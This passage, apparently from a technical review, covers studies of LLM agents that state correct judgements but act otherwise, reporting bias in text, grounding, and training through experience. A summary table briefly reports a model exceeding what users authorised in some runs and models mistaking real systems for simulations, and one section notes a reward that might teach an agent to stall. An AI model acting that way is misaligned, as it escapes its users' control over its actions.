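Researchers differ on what counts as knowing the right action. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts models that can write out a correct procedure but can't carry it out. Other studies only require the model to describe its situation correctly, which is a weaker test because a correct description doesn't always make the right action obvious.

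### A game with untried buttons

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used a bandit task to measure the gap between stating the right action and taking it. The player chooses among several buttons and has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. Each press pays a random amount around that button's average, which the player doesn't know. The best button so far may pay reasonably well, but an untried one might pay more.

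A well-known rule for this game, called upper confidence bound, gives each button a score:

$$\text{score} = \bar r + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the button's average payout so far, $n$ is the number of times the player has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player has rarely tried. Here is an example after ten presses:

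| Button | Presses | Average payout | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 1.36 |
| Blue | 2 | 0.40 | 1.52 | 1.92 |
| Green | 0 | none | infinite | infinite |

A greedy player would press red again because it has the highest average. A player following the rule would press green, and would rank blue above red because two presses are weak evidence of blue's average.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, to write down the rule, calculate the scores and choose accordingly. They counted its working as right if the button with the highest score in the working really had the highest score. Over 64 games, its decisions divided like this:

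| | Pressed the right button | Pressed the best button already tried | Pressed another button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working right | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% |
| Working wrong | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

By these figures, the model's working was right in about 90% of decisions (the paper's text gives 87% in one place and 89% in another), but it pressed the right button in only 22%. When its working was right, it made the greedy choice 64% of the time.

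The model could make these greedy errors only while some button was still untried. Once a player has tried every button, the best one tried is also the best overall, and the study counts pressing it as right. If the model ignored the same button for 30 turns, it made the same error 30 times. These errors are good evidence that the model neglected untried options, but not that it fails to act on 64% of what it knows.

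In one reply, after pressing two buttons a total of 11 times, the model gave the untried buttons an infinite score and called them "highly prioritized for exploration". It then chose green, which it had already pressed seven times, because green's score was "high enough to warrant another try". It also miscalculated the two pressed buttons' scores as 1.17 and 1.47 instead of 1.58 and 1.62, but that can't explain the choice, since any finite score is less than infinity.

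A badly worded prompt could also produce this behaviour. Schmied and colleagues report in the final 2026 version of their paper that the findings stayed similar with other prompts, including instructions to prefer untried buttons and hints that an infinite score beats any other, but they give no figures. The model also gave its working and its choice in the same reply, so the mismatch between them can't come from asking two separate questions. But the model may have been repeating a familiar formula, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determines a model's choice.

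### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on two smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models wrote their reasoning, pressed a button and received the payout as their score. After training, both generally came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button, although in one setting the 9-billion model did better without the training. The share of available buttons that the smaller model tried also rose by about 12 percentage points. When the researchers added an extra point for pressing an untried button, that share rose from 50% to 70%.

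Training also reduced a cruder error. The smallest model tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if that button gave low rewards. For buttons repeated up to ten times, training cut the share of such choices from 70% to 35%. The 27-billion-parameter model mostly avoided this error without training.

None of this directly shows that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. Schmied and colleagues measured the gap on the 27-billion-parameter model, because the smaller models had trouble calculating the scores, but they trained only the smaller ones. A model could learn to try more buttons without acting on its own calculations any more often.

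Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, tried to narrow the gap between what agents state and what they do when answering questions about scientific papers. Such an agent may correctly judge that the answer is in another section but keep repeating the same search. The researchers trained small models to draft a plan and then follow it. Scores that combine accuracy with the number of steps rose by an average of 5.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 3.2% for one with 7 billion. The agents became more efficient, but these scores don't measure whether their actions matched their statements, so they can't show that the gap narrowed.

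Schmied and colleagues found that Gemma 2 27B played the bandit game almost as well as the rule when they made it press every button once at the start. The model could use the payouts once it had seen them, but it didn't try all the buttons on its own.

### Newer models and a correct diagnosis

Gemma 2 is small by current standards, but newer models can also act badly after a correct judgement. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 managed an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks. The agents saw only noisy signs of hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier. When placing an order, the agent had to explain in the same tool call what it believed was happening.

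The models identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Deb and Krishnan scored the models' costs on a scale where 0 matches a simple reordering rule that ignores all signs of the problems, and 1 matches a program that calculates the probability of each problem from the same observations. The four models scored between −0.23 and 0.62, and two did worse than the reordering rule.

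In the scenarios with long-lasting congestion, the importer was out of stock at the end of 34% to 43% of the weeks in which the models correctly identified a problem. Some of these shortages may have been hard to avoid, because problems are easiest to notice in the worst weeks, when it is also hardest to get supplies. The two models with the lowest scores ran out least often in weeks when they had identified a problem, but they seem to have spent more on preventing shortages than the shortages would have cost.

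An agent that knows the port is congested may still not know what to order. Stopping orders until the port clears is expensive, though it seems sensible, because goods ordered during the congestion arrive as it clears. Deb and Krishnan's results suggest that misreading is unlikely to explain most of the losses, but they don't show whether the agents had a bad plan or failed to follow a good one.

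### Beliefs, values and moves in a grid

An agent can make a wrong move because it misjudges the situation, values the wrong outcome, or makes a choice that follows neither its beliefs nor its values. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They asked the open model gpt-oss-20b to cross a small grid, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, with the whole grid visible at every step.

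To estimate the agent's beliefs, the researchers trained small programs called probes to read its position, and whether it had the key and had opened the door, from the model's internal numbers. To estimate its values, they worked backwards from its moves, looking for a value for each state of the game that would make those moves sensible. The belief-action gap is the expected value lost by the move it chose:

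$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\big[g(s_{a'})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[g(s_a)\big],$$

where $a$ is the chosen move, $a'$ ranges over all the possible moves, and $g(s_a)$ is the value of the state that move $a$ leads to. The averages run over the states the agent might be in, according to the probes.

Suppose the probes assign a probability of 80% to the agent being in one cell and 20% to it being in the next. Moving right leads to a state worth 2 from the first cell and 0 from the second, so its expected value is 1.6. Moving up leads to a state worth 0.5 from the first cell and 1 from the second, so its expected value is 0.6. If the agent moves up, the gap between the expected values of the better action and the one it took is 1.

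Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to move immediately and 0.27 when it reasoned first. The gap was smaller even though the probes located the agent less precisely after reasoning. Their top prediction was within one cell of the true position 96% of the time before reasoning and 61% after.

The estimated values are the weakest part of this measurement. They predicted only 29% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from errors in the estimated values.

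The model's internal numbers did contain useful information about the best move. In a separate test with four rooms, the same kind of probe predicted 96% of the best moves when trained on them, and 45% of the agent's actual moves when trained on those. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

Asking the model directly has a similar limitation. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, it correctly said in a separate session that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues point out that a separate question may bring out information that played no part in the original decision, and three hand-picked failures can't show how often this happens.

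The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points to ask which move it preferred and to pose six questions about its situation. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but any of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct. Misreading these six facts can't explain those 66 changes, although the model may have misjudged something else, such as the best route.

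The written reasoning did influence the choice. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence stating that the model's second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move every time when it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

### Reading the situation and choosing the next step

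*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) compared systems' factual answers with their actions in 19,663 situations, including household simulations, text games and customer service. The study covered 17 fast systems that choose from a list without writing any reasoning, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons first. Each system chose the next action and separately answered questions such as whether the last action had worked and what the agent was holding.

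| System | All facts right | Wrong action when all facts were right | Wrong action when a fact was wrong | Share of errors with all facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 83% | 21% | 38% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89% | 17% | 32% | 81% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 11% | 30% | 85% |

The six most accurate systems answered every factual question correctly in 73% to 85% of the cases where they took the wrong action. Misreading still matters, because it makes a wrong action two to three times as likely, but strong systems usually get every fact right, so most of their errors occur without a misreading.

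The scoring was also sometimes too strict. Li and colleagues worked out the consequences of actions that were scored as wrong even though GPT-6.1 had read the situation correctly. In one household simulation, 34% of these actions were as good as the expected answer, and in a cooking game, 96% were.

Customer-service cases allowed a cleaner comparison. The researchers changed one field in a record so that company policy required a different action. Four of the strongest fast systems answered every question about the changed records correctly but changed their action in only 22% to 57% of the matched cases.

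A system could answer every question correctly and still lack another fact it needed. To rule this out, Li and colleagues built 1,200 situations in which four facts and a short list of rules fully determined the right action. The system had to apply the first rule whose condition was true.

| What the system received with the rules | JEV | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The history of events | 79% | 93% |
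| A list of the facts, without the history | 100% | 100% |
| The history and the system's own earlier answers | 97% | 93% |

JEV could find the facts in the history and apply the rules to a list of facts, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. In about half of its errors, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one. In most of the others, it acted on a fact that was true but irrelevant. When an ordinary program applied the rules to JEV's own answers, 99.6% of the actions were right. The survey similarly recommends letting ordinary software execute a procedure that the model can state.

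This test is the best answer to the objection that the gap comes from asking two different questions. The facts left only one right action, and most of JEV's errors disappeared when the decision prompt included its own answers. Including GPT-6.1's own answers didn't help it. Only 26 of its 86 errors came with all four facts right, so most involved misreading.

Household tasks have no list of rules to follow, so the agent has to work out its next sub-goal. For example, an agent holding a dirty mug that it has to clean and put on a shelf should go to the sink next. If it goes to the shelf instead, it may have read the situation correctly but chosen the wrong sub-goal.

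On 644 household situations, JEV chose the right action 72% of the time. Giving it the relevant facts added 5 percentage points, while giving it the next sub-goal added 16. With both, it was right 93% of the time. In 41% of its original errors, JEV had answered the factual questions correctly but named the wrong sub-goal, so those errors are failures of planning. In another 37%, it got both right and still chose the wrong action, which fits the idea of a knowing-doing gap much better.

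Knowing the next sub-goal helped the other fast systems by about 6 to 28 points but helped GPT-6.1 by less than 1. GPT-6.1 chose the right action 95% of the time but named the expected sub-goal in only 35% of the situations. By that measure, it would have a large gap in the opposite direction, acting correctly without being able to state the next step. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-6.1 doesn't choose its actions through the sub-goals used in their test, so its answers about them are a poor guide to its knowledge.

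## Which errors come from learning from text?

Missing knowledge can't explain why an agent acts against its own correct judgement. For errors about time, distance, quantity and cost, though, an obvious suspect is that the model learned about the world by reading. The argument has four steps:

1. People write down how long work takes them, how big things are and what they cost, so a model can learn these figures from text.
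2. People leave out whatever is too ordinary to mention, so the text is a distorted sample of the world.
3. Text doesn't react to its reader, so a model that only reads never finds out what its own actions lead to.
4. The model's estimates about its own actions will therefore be wrong in a consistent direction.

Garikaparthi offers a version of this argument about time as a hypothesis but does not test it. The argument's weak point is its last step, because a model could learn from distorted text, get no feedback, and still err in both directions.

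### What people leave out

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The phrase "was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed". They use the term "reporting bias" for this mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them.

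Their figures for crashes show how large the mismatch can be. The last column divides the mentions by the crashes:

| | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web text also covers other years and countries, so only the comparison between the rows means much. There were about 1,200 motorcycle crashes for every plane crash, but a program that judged frequency by mentions would conclude that planes crash more than twice as often as motorcycles.

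Gordon and Van Durme argue that text omits ordinary facts because people tell each other things that are new and interesting. They mention that a man has one leg, but not that he has two. People also hardly ever write down what they knew before they could talk, such as that you can't grab something out of reach.

However, text can imply ordinary facts without stating them. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Counting explicit statements misses these hints, but a model trained to predict the next word may learn from them.

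Research on colour suggests that large models overcome some of the bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared the colours people give for objects with the colours mentioned in text. The match was worst for objects with a single typical colour, whose colour is most obvious. Smaller models amplified this kind of bias, but *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that very large text-only models such as PaLM and GPT-3 overcame some forms of it.

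*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) also cites studies in which models trained on both pictures and text did better on visual facts than models trained on text alone. It cites a parallel in humans, that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals reflect the poor information in what sighted people say. This is fairly good evidence that relying on language causes errors about colour, though none of these studies had a model act on its beliefs.

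We can't predict the direction of an agent's errors from reporting bias. If people write about lateness 15 times as often as punctuality, a model might learn to expect delays and overestimate how long things take. But in the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius tended to quote delivery times that were too short.

### What reading can't tell a model about itself

According to Garikaparthi, a model forecasting its own running time has learned how long tasks take people but has no access to its own speed. Writing 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a home computer.

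More reading wouldn't teach a model how fast it runs, and practice might not either. A model that learned its speed on fast chips would underestimate how long a task would take if its developer later ran it on slow ones. This error comes more from lacking a way to measure its current speed than from a fault in how the model learned. A person asked to forecast the running time of an unfamiliar computer would have the same difficulty.

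Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that agents might base their forecasts on typical tool durations learned from timestamped tool calls in their training data, or on an assumed speed at which they generate text. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

The third step of the argument, that the model gets no feedback, is true of pre-training but not of later stages of training. Current agents have practised in thousands of environments. But an environment that scores only whether a program works does little to teach the model how long the work took.

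Learning from text would make a model's forecasts too long only if the model also assumed that it takes as long as people do. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did this only in part, since they forecast much less time for themselves than for a human professional. The two small open models in Garikaparthi's tests had also learned mainly from text, but they tended to guess too low. Learning from text may therefore contribute to the long forecasts, but it doesn't produce them in every model.

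### Can text alone give words a meaning?

This argument comes out of an older debate about grounding. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a model trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They define meaning as a relation between an expression and what the speaker wants to communicate by it, which is usually about something outside language, and text contains only the expressions.

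In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers in one person's place. It can keep up small talk, and when the other person sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply followed similar messages before. But when she is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are. Bender and Koller gave the same plea to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

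In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on every Java program on GitHub, a site where people share code, but never shown what any program does with an input. They argue that the model can't learn to run a program, because nothing in its training links code to the results of running it.

The strict argument that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone allows two important exceptions. Shared code often includes tests that state what a program should return for a given input, and a model able to interpret these tests would have some grounding. Pictures and records of interaction can also provide it. Current agents have all of these, and they also run code and read the results, so the strict argument no longer applies to them.

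Even if Bender and Koller's argument applied to these agents, it would predict failures to connect words to things. The octopus in their thought experiment could read enough messages about coconuts to state their usual weight correctly and still be unable to pick one out on a beach. The argument gives no reason to expect forecasts that are three times too long or distances that are 5% too short.

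Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, make a more gradual argument, which is easier to apply to agents. They describe five "world scopes", each of which gives a learner more to learn from:

| World scope | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Small, carefully prepared collections of text |
| Internet | Text from across the web |
| Perception | Pictures, sound and touch |
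| Embodiment | Acting and observing the results |
| Social | Dealing with other people |

Bisk and colleagues call perception the main source of reporting bias, because writers assume their readers see and hear the same things. They expected that hours of video would help a model judge whether a car fits through a tunnel, but argued that the model would have to throw things to learn whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes the better frisbee.

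The frisbee question is hard to use as a test today because anyone can write down the answer, and models can learn from the paper, which is now on the web. Answering the tunnel question takes more than Bisk and colleagues suggested, because pictures alone don't determine metric scale.

The scheme helps describe what current agents lack, since they have mostly practiced acting in software. An agent can have a lot of experience using a terminal but little working in a kitchen, so asking whether it has "experience" is too broad.

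### Maps learned from names

One reply to the argument is that models learn more than a collection of phrases from text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the world inside the Llama-2 language models. They gave the models place names and recorded the numbers they computed internally. They then trained a linear formula, called a probe, to predict each place's latitude and longitude from those numbers, and tested it on places not used in training. They did the same for dates, such as the years historical figures died.

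They scored the predictions with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average of the true values. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For the largest Llama-2 model, the score was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.36 for places in New York City. It was 0.84 for years of death.

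A high probe score doesn't prove that the model has a map. If the model's internal numbers record only which country a place is in, the probe could learn where each country is and put Paris and Marseille at the same point in the middle of France. Its score for the whole world would still be high, even though the two cities are about 660 kilometres apart.

To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with whole countries left out. The probes then placed the missing countries in roughly the right direction but the wrong position. On average, they put 16% of other places closer to a missing place's true location than they put the missing place itself. The figure was 7% when the country was included in training, and random guessing would give 50%. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned about location.

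They also found signs that the model uses its information about dates. In one test, the prompt said that a song, film or book "was written in 19", and the model had to fill in the decade. Changing just one of the model's internal numbers could change its prediction.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the probing with word vectors, which are much simpler than a language model. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to appear with. Barenholtz represented each name by averaging the vectors of its words. These averages scored between 0.50 and 0.59 for places around the world and between 0.42 and 0.57 for years of death.

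Llama-2 did considerably better, but mostly because it put places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or a century, both methods ordered places and people poorly. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which don't confuse two people of the same name, did as well on years of death as the smallest Llama-2 model. Barenholtz didn't test whether models act on such information, so the results don't contradict the experiment with the decades.

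Other studies have tested whether models track the positions of objects in a described scene, which is closer to what an agent needs. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) could read objects' positions from models' internal activations, and their interventions suggested that the models used this information. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports a similar but weaker result, with probes scoring at most about 0.40. It describes the spatial information as fragmented, short-lived and only loosely connected to the models' decisions.

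Models can evidently learn a rough geography from text, but the information gets worse as the scale gets smaller, and a robot works at a much smaller scale than New York City. These learned maps also aren't a model of causes and effects, as Gurnee and Tegmark write, so they don't help an agent foresee what happens when it turns in a doorway.

General knowledge seems to help a little indoors. When Liu and colleagues gave models the questions from ActSpace-Bench without the pictures, the six proprietary models scored between 39 and 44 out of 100, compared with 28 for random guessing. They probably relied on how rooms usually look, which they could have learned from text or pictures.

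### People make such errors too

Another reply is that people misjudge time and distance despite a lifetime of experience, as the thesis students and the ActSpace-Bench annotators did. An agent's poor estimate is therefore not enough to show that it lacks experience.

The reply doesn't rule out text as the cause, however, because people and agents may make similar errors for different reasons. Fable 5.1 ran over on short requests and stopped early on long ones, which resembles Vierordt's law, the human tendency to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. But Ofengenden and Andriushchenko give a simpler explanation, that Fable mostly worked until the task was done. People and agents also tend to err in opposite directions when they forecast their own work.

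### Telling the causes apart

Nobody can remove text from a finished model to see whether its errors disappear, but researchers can change other things and see whether the errors change too.

The easiest test is to supply the missing information. If the error disappears, the model could use the information but lacked it. If the error persists, as the too-short distance estimates did when Liu and colleagues provided all the necessary views, the lack of that information wasn't the problem. The test can mislead when the supplied information is really the answer. A tape measure improves anyone's estimate of a distance, even if they already judge distances well.

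Running the same model in a different harness shows how much of an error depends on the software. Harnesses can differ in what they permit and in what evidence they leave in the record. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, the correlation between the number of visible events in a session and its running time was 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. Each harness ran different models, so the software may not account for all of that difference.

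Liu and colleagues tested memory by showing models either all the pictures from a random walk through a room or only the first one and the last eight, keeping the route and questions the same. With the shorter memory, GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 61.8 to 43.2 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 70.1 to 61.7. In a separate check, GPT-6.1 Terra could give a position for 91% of the objects it had seen if their pictures were still in its context, and for 15% if they weren't. The harness had kept a written record of every movement, but this wasn't enough to keep track of the objects.

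Comparisons between models with different later training are harder to interpret, because the models usually differ in other ways too. ActSpace-Bench included seven models that their developers had trained specifically on spatial or physical reasoning. None scored more than one point higher with the ideal views than with no pictures. This may be because such training doesn't help, or because all seven models were small, since other small models also did badly.

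Comparing the agent with people on the same task shows whether the task is hard for everyone. The comparison is fair only if the people get the same information, tools and time as the agent.

The table below applies these tests to the errors found so far. A cause is "supported" if changing it reduced the error, "not supported" if the error persisted after the change, and "mixed" if the results conflict or have another plausible explanation. It is "untested" if nobody has changed it in a way that could settle the question.

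| Error | Most informative result | Cause other than text | Learning from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting too much time for its own work | Agents forecast less time for themselves than for people, but often still too much | Unknown running speed: untested | Mixed |
| Misjudging time already spent | A clock made estimates almost exact | Missing clock: supported | Untested |
| Ignoring time that has passed elsewhere | Timestamps helped little, but training on written examples helped greatly | Missing timestamps: mixed | Mixed |
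| Bargaining past a deadline | A countdown clearly helped in five of ten model configurations | Missing countdown: mixed | Untested |
| Judging distances slightly too short | The bias remained when models had all the necessary views | Missing views: not supported | Untested |
| Misjudging the size of objects | Exact measurements raised a small model's score from 0.58 to 0.97 | Missing measurements: supported | Untested |
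| Ordering the wrong quantity | A new model in the café ordered too little instead of too much | Forgotten orders: untested | Untested |
| Selling below cost | Compulsory checks made prices more realistic, but other things changed too | Failure to check: mixed | Untested |
| Forecasting too few tokens | Forecasts were too low even when the count left out reread text | Overlooked rereading: mixed | Untested |
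| Going beyond what the user authorised | One model did so in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the harness | Permissive harness: supported | Untested |
| Taking a real system for a simulation | Extra training on limits reduced biased reasoning | Later training: mixed | Untested |
| Acting against a correct judgement | Including a system's own answers in the prompt helped JEV but not GPT-6.1 Sol | Trouble reading and deciding at once: mixed | Untested |

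No row of the table marks learning from text as "supported". The evidence on forecasts of running time conflicts. The agents' errors lean towards human durations, but GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which shared a harness, overestimated by very different amounts. Further training corrected much of the error about time that passes elsewhere, so the earlier training lacked something. The gap could have been in the web text, in later stages of that earlier training, or in both.

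Text may still be the cause of an error labeled "untested". All of these models learned from large amounts of text, so there is no similar model trained without it for comparison. An error that differs between models, such as the café's orders, must have some further cause. An error that nearly all models share, such as the short distances in 20 of 23 models, is more likely to come from text, but the models also learned from pictures, which could be the cause instead.

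### The experiment that would settle it

A better test would start with three copies of one pre-trained model. The first practises in an environment, for example by placing orders and waiting for deliveries. The second reads written records of that practice, and the third reads the same amount of ordinary text. All three then do the same unfamiliar job in a real environment, with the same harness and instruments.

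| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the copy that practised improves | Acting teaches something that reading about the same events doesn't |
| The copy that practised and the copy that read its records both improve | Ordinary text lacks the information, but a model can learn it by reading |
| None of the copies improves | The cause is something else, such as a missing instrument |

The second result would matter a great deal for the argument, which often conflates the claim that existing text leaves things out with the claim that no text could teach those things. Reporting bias is evidence only for the first claim.

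None of the studies behind the verdicts compared matched models with and without experience in a real environment. Schneider and colleagues came closest by comparing two copies of one small model, but both copies practised, and the test was another simulated game. Cheng and colleagues' models learned from written conversations alone when to repeat a search, which fits the second result, but the study included no copy that learned by waiting.

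## Does practice in environments correct the errors?

Developers can try to train an error away without knowing what caused it. Cheng and colleagues did this by using written conversations to teach small models when to repeat a search. A more ambitious proposal is to let models act and learn from what happens.

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a model trained to imitate people inherits their mistaken assumptions, and must test those assumptions against the world to overcome them. They also object to scores based on human judgement. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is predicting how the cake will turn out, which someone could find out by eating it. Silver and Sutton use "grounded" for rewards that measure consequences, such as cost, profit, error rates and distance.

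Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn from streams of experience lasting months or years, because some consequences arrive late. Their best example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. A proof checker responds quickly, but a bakery may take a day to deliver, and they acknowledge that agents can't gain physical experience faster than the world allows.

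### Three ways to learn from acting

In reinforcement learning on outcomes, only the result of an attempt counts. Suppose an agent is learning to order 40 kilograms of flour from a simulated wholesaler:

1. The agent attempts the order several times, for example eight.
2. A checking program gives each attempt a score, such as 1 for a correct order and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program makes the actions in above-average attempts likelier and those in below-average attempts less likely.

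A common version, called GRPO, measures how far each score $r_i$ is from the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight get the same score, every $A_i$ is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. The score also doesn't reveal which step of a failed attempt was the mistake.

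In outcome prediction, the model learns what an action will change:

1. The agent enters "40" in the quantity field.
2. The harness records the reply, "40 sacks, €720".
3. The training program shows the model the order form and the action, and trains it to predict that reply.

This needs no score, and a wrong order teaches the model as much about the form as a right one.

In self-reflection, the model learns from its own trials by comparing them with an expert's:

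1. At one step of an expert's demonstration, the agent proposes an action of its own.
2. The harness runs both actions and records what each one changed.
3. The model writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, for example that the field counts sacks and two are enough.
4. The training program trains the model to write such an explanation and then take the expert's action.

No one has to score the trials, but someone has to supply the demonstration.

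### Learning from the results of one's own actions

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, tested outcome prediction and self-reflection on three small models in eight environments. They compared both methods with plain imitation of experts, using the same number of training steps. Both did better than imitation in all 24 combinations of model and environment, by between 0.6 and 18.4 percentage points. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

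| Environment | Imitation | Outcome prediction | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| WebShop (simulated online shop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| TravelPlanner (planning trips within constraints) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (realistic websites) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Outcome prediction helped most where actions had regular effects, as in the online shop, while self-reflection helped most with planning, where an agent has to meet several constraints at once.

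A comparison by Zhang and colleagues helps separate the effect of observed results from the effect of extra training text. They had a model explain the expert's actions without seeing what any alternative led to. Training on these explanations lowered its WebShop score from 47.3% to 25.0%, while training on explanations based on observed results raised it to 58.2%. The observed results may not account for the whole difference, because the two sets of explanations also differed in whether they discussed alternatives. Still, the comparison is good evidence that trying actions can teach a model something that reasoning about them can't.

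Early experience also led to better results from later reinforcement learning. In three environments, models first trained with outcome prediction or self-reflection performed better after the same reinforcement learning than models first trained with imitation.

The NVIDIA team that trained on records of agents' work found that training a model to predict tools' replies made the finished model worse. Zhang and colleagues' models predicted replies to their own actions, in a separate stage before they learned to act. Either difference could explain why the two results conflict.

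An agent that can predict outcomes could also imagine them before it acts. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026), which used a simulated household, found that much of the benefit of imagining outcomes came from restating what the agent already knew. It warns that an agent that trusts its own optimistic predictions may act when the conditions for an action aren't met. Moving files into a folder that was never created is an error of this kind.

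These scores all measure task completion, so they are evidence that agents act better after practice, but not that their estimates of time, cost or distance become less biased.

### Practising against a clock

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, put time into the score. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a timer it could consult and a time limit for each task. The model first imitated examples from larger models that worked under time limits. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

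$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if late}\\ r_f & \text{if on time but wrong}\\ r_f + r + \lambda \sin\!\left(\dfrac{\pi}{2}\cdot\dfrac{t}{T}\right) & \text{if on time and right,}\end{cases}$$

where $t$ is the time taken, $T$ the limit, $r_f$ a fixed reward for a punctual, correctly formatted answer and $r$ the reward for being right. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards the model for using the time available. The sine is 0.71 when the model uses half of the limit and 0.99 when it uses 90%, so there is little to gain by cutting it close.

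Ma and colleagues also multiplied the model's thinking time by varying factors before reporting it, to imitate faster and slower computers. If the model had memorised its own speed, it would often have been late, so it had to learn to use the timer.

They then set limits at three quarters of the time needed without a limit. These are the shares of questions finished on time:

| Training | AIME (competition maths) | GPQA (science) | MATH |
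|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Imitation | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Imitation, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with time limits | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Imitation brought most of the improvement. The further gain on AIME is about two questions, if the set has 30 as the percentages suggest.

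The timer alone was often not enough. DeepSeek-V3.2 used it on every question but finished only a third of the AIME questions on time. GPT-5.1 used it on 40% of the AIME questions and 8% of the others. Both models have successors that may do better, as GPT-6 Astra's on-time finishes suggest.

The trained model also scored much higher than Qwen3-8B on four text games with time limits. All four were among the 16 games in its training set, so these scores don't show that it can manage time in an unfamiliar game.

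The reward for using up time could teach an agent that already has the right answer to wait, since waiting earns it slightly more. Astra sometimes did something similar when it slept until a requested hour was up. This is only an inference from the formula. In the one maths example that Ma and colleagues print in full, the model checked the timer twice and answered after 1.36 of its 5.31 seconds.

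### A robot that remembers its own steps

A robot's own movement can supply the known length that a camera image lacks. *VISTA* (Guerrier, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) used this to steer several kinds of robot, including a humanoid. It takes camera images and produces the next points on the robot's path, using a network much smaller than a language model.

To work on different robots, such networks express a path in steps instead of metres. The robot's software converts steps to metres by multiplying by

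$$\text{step size} = \frac{\text{maximum speed}}{\text{decisions per second}}.$$

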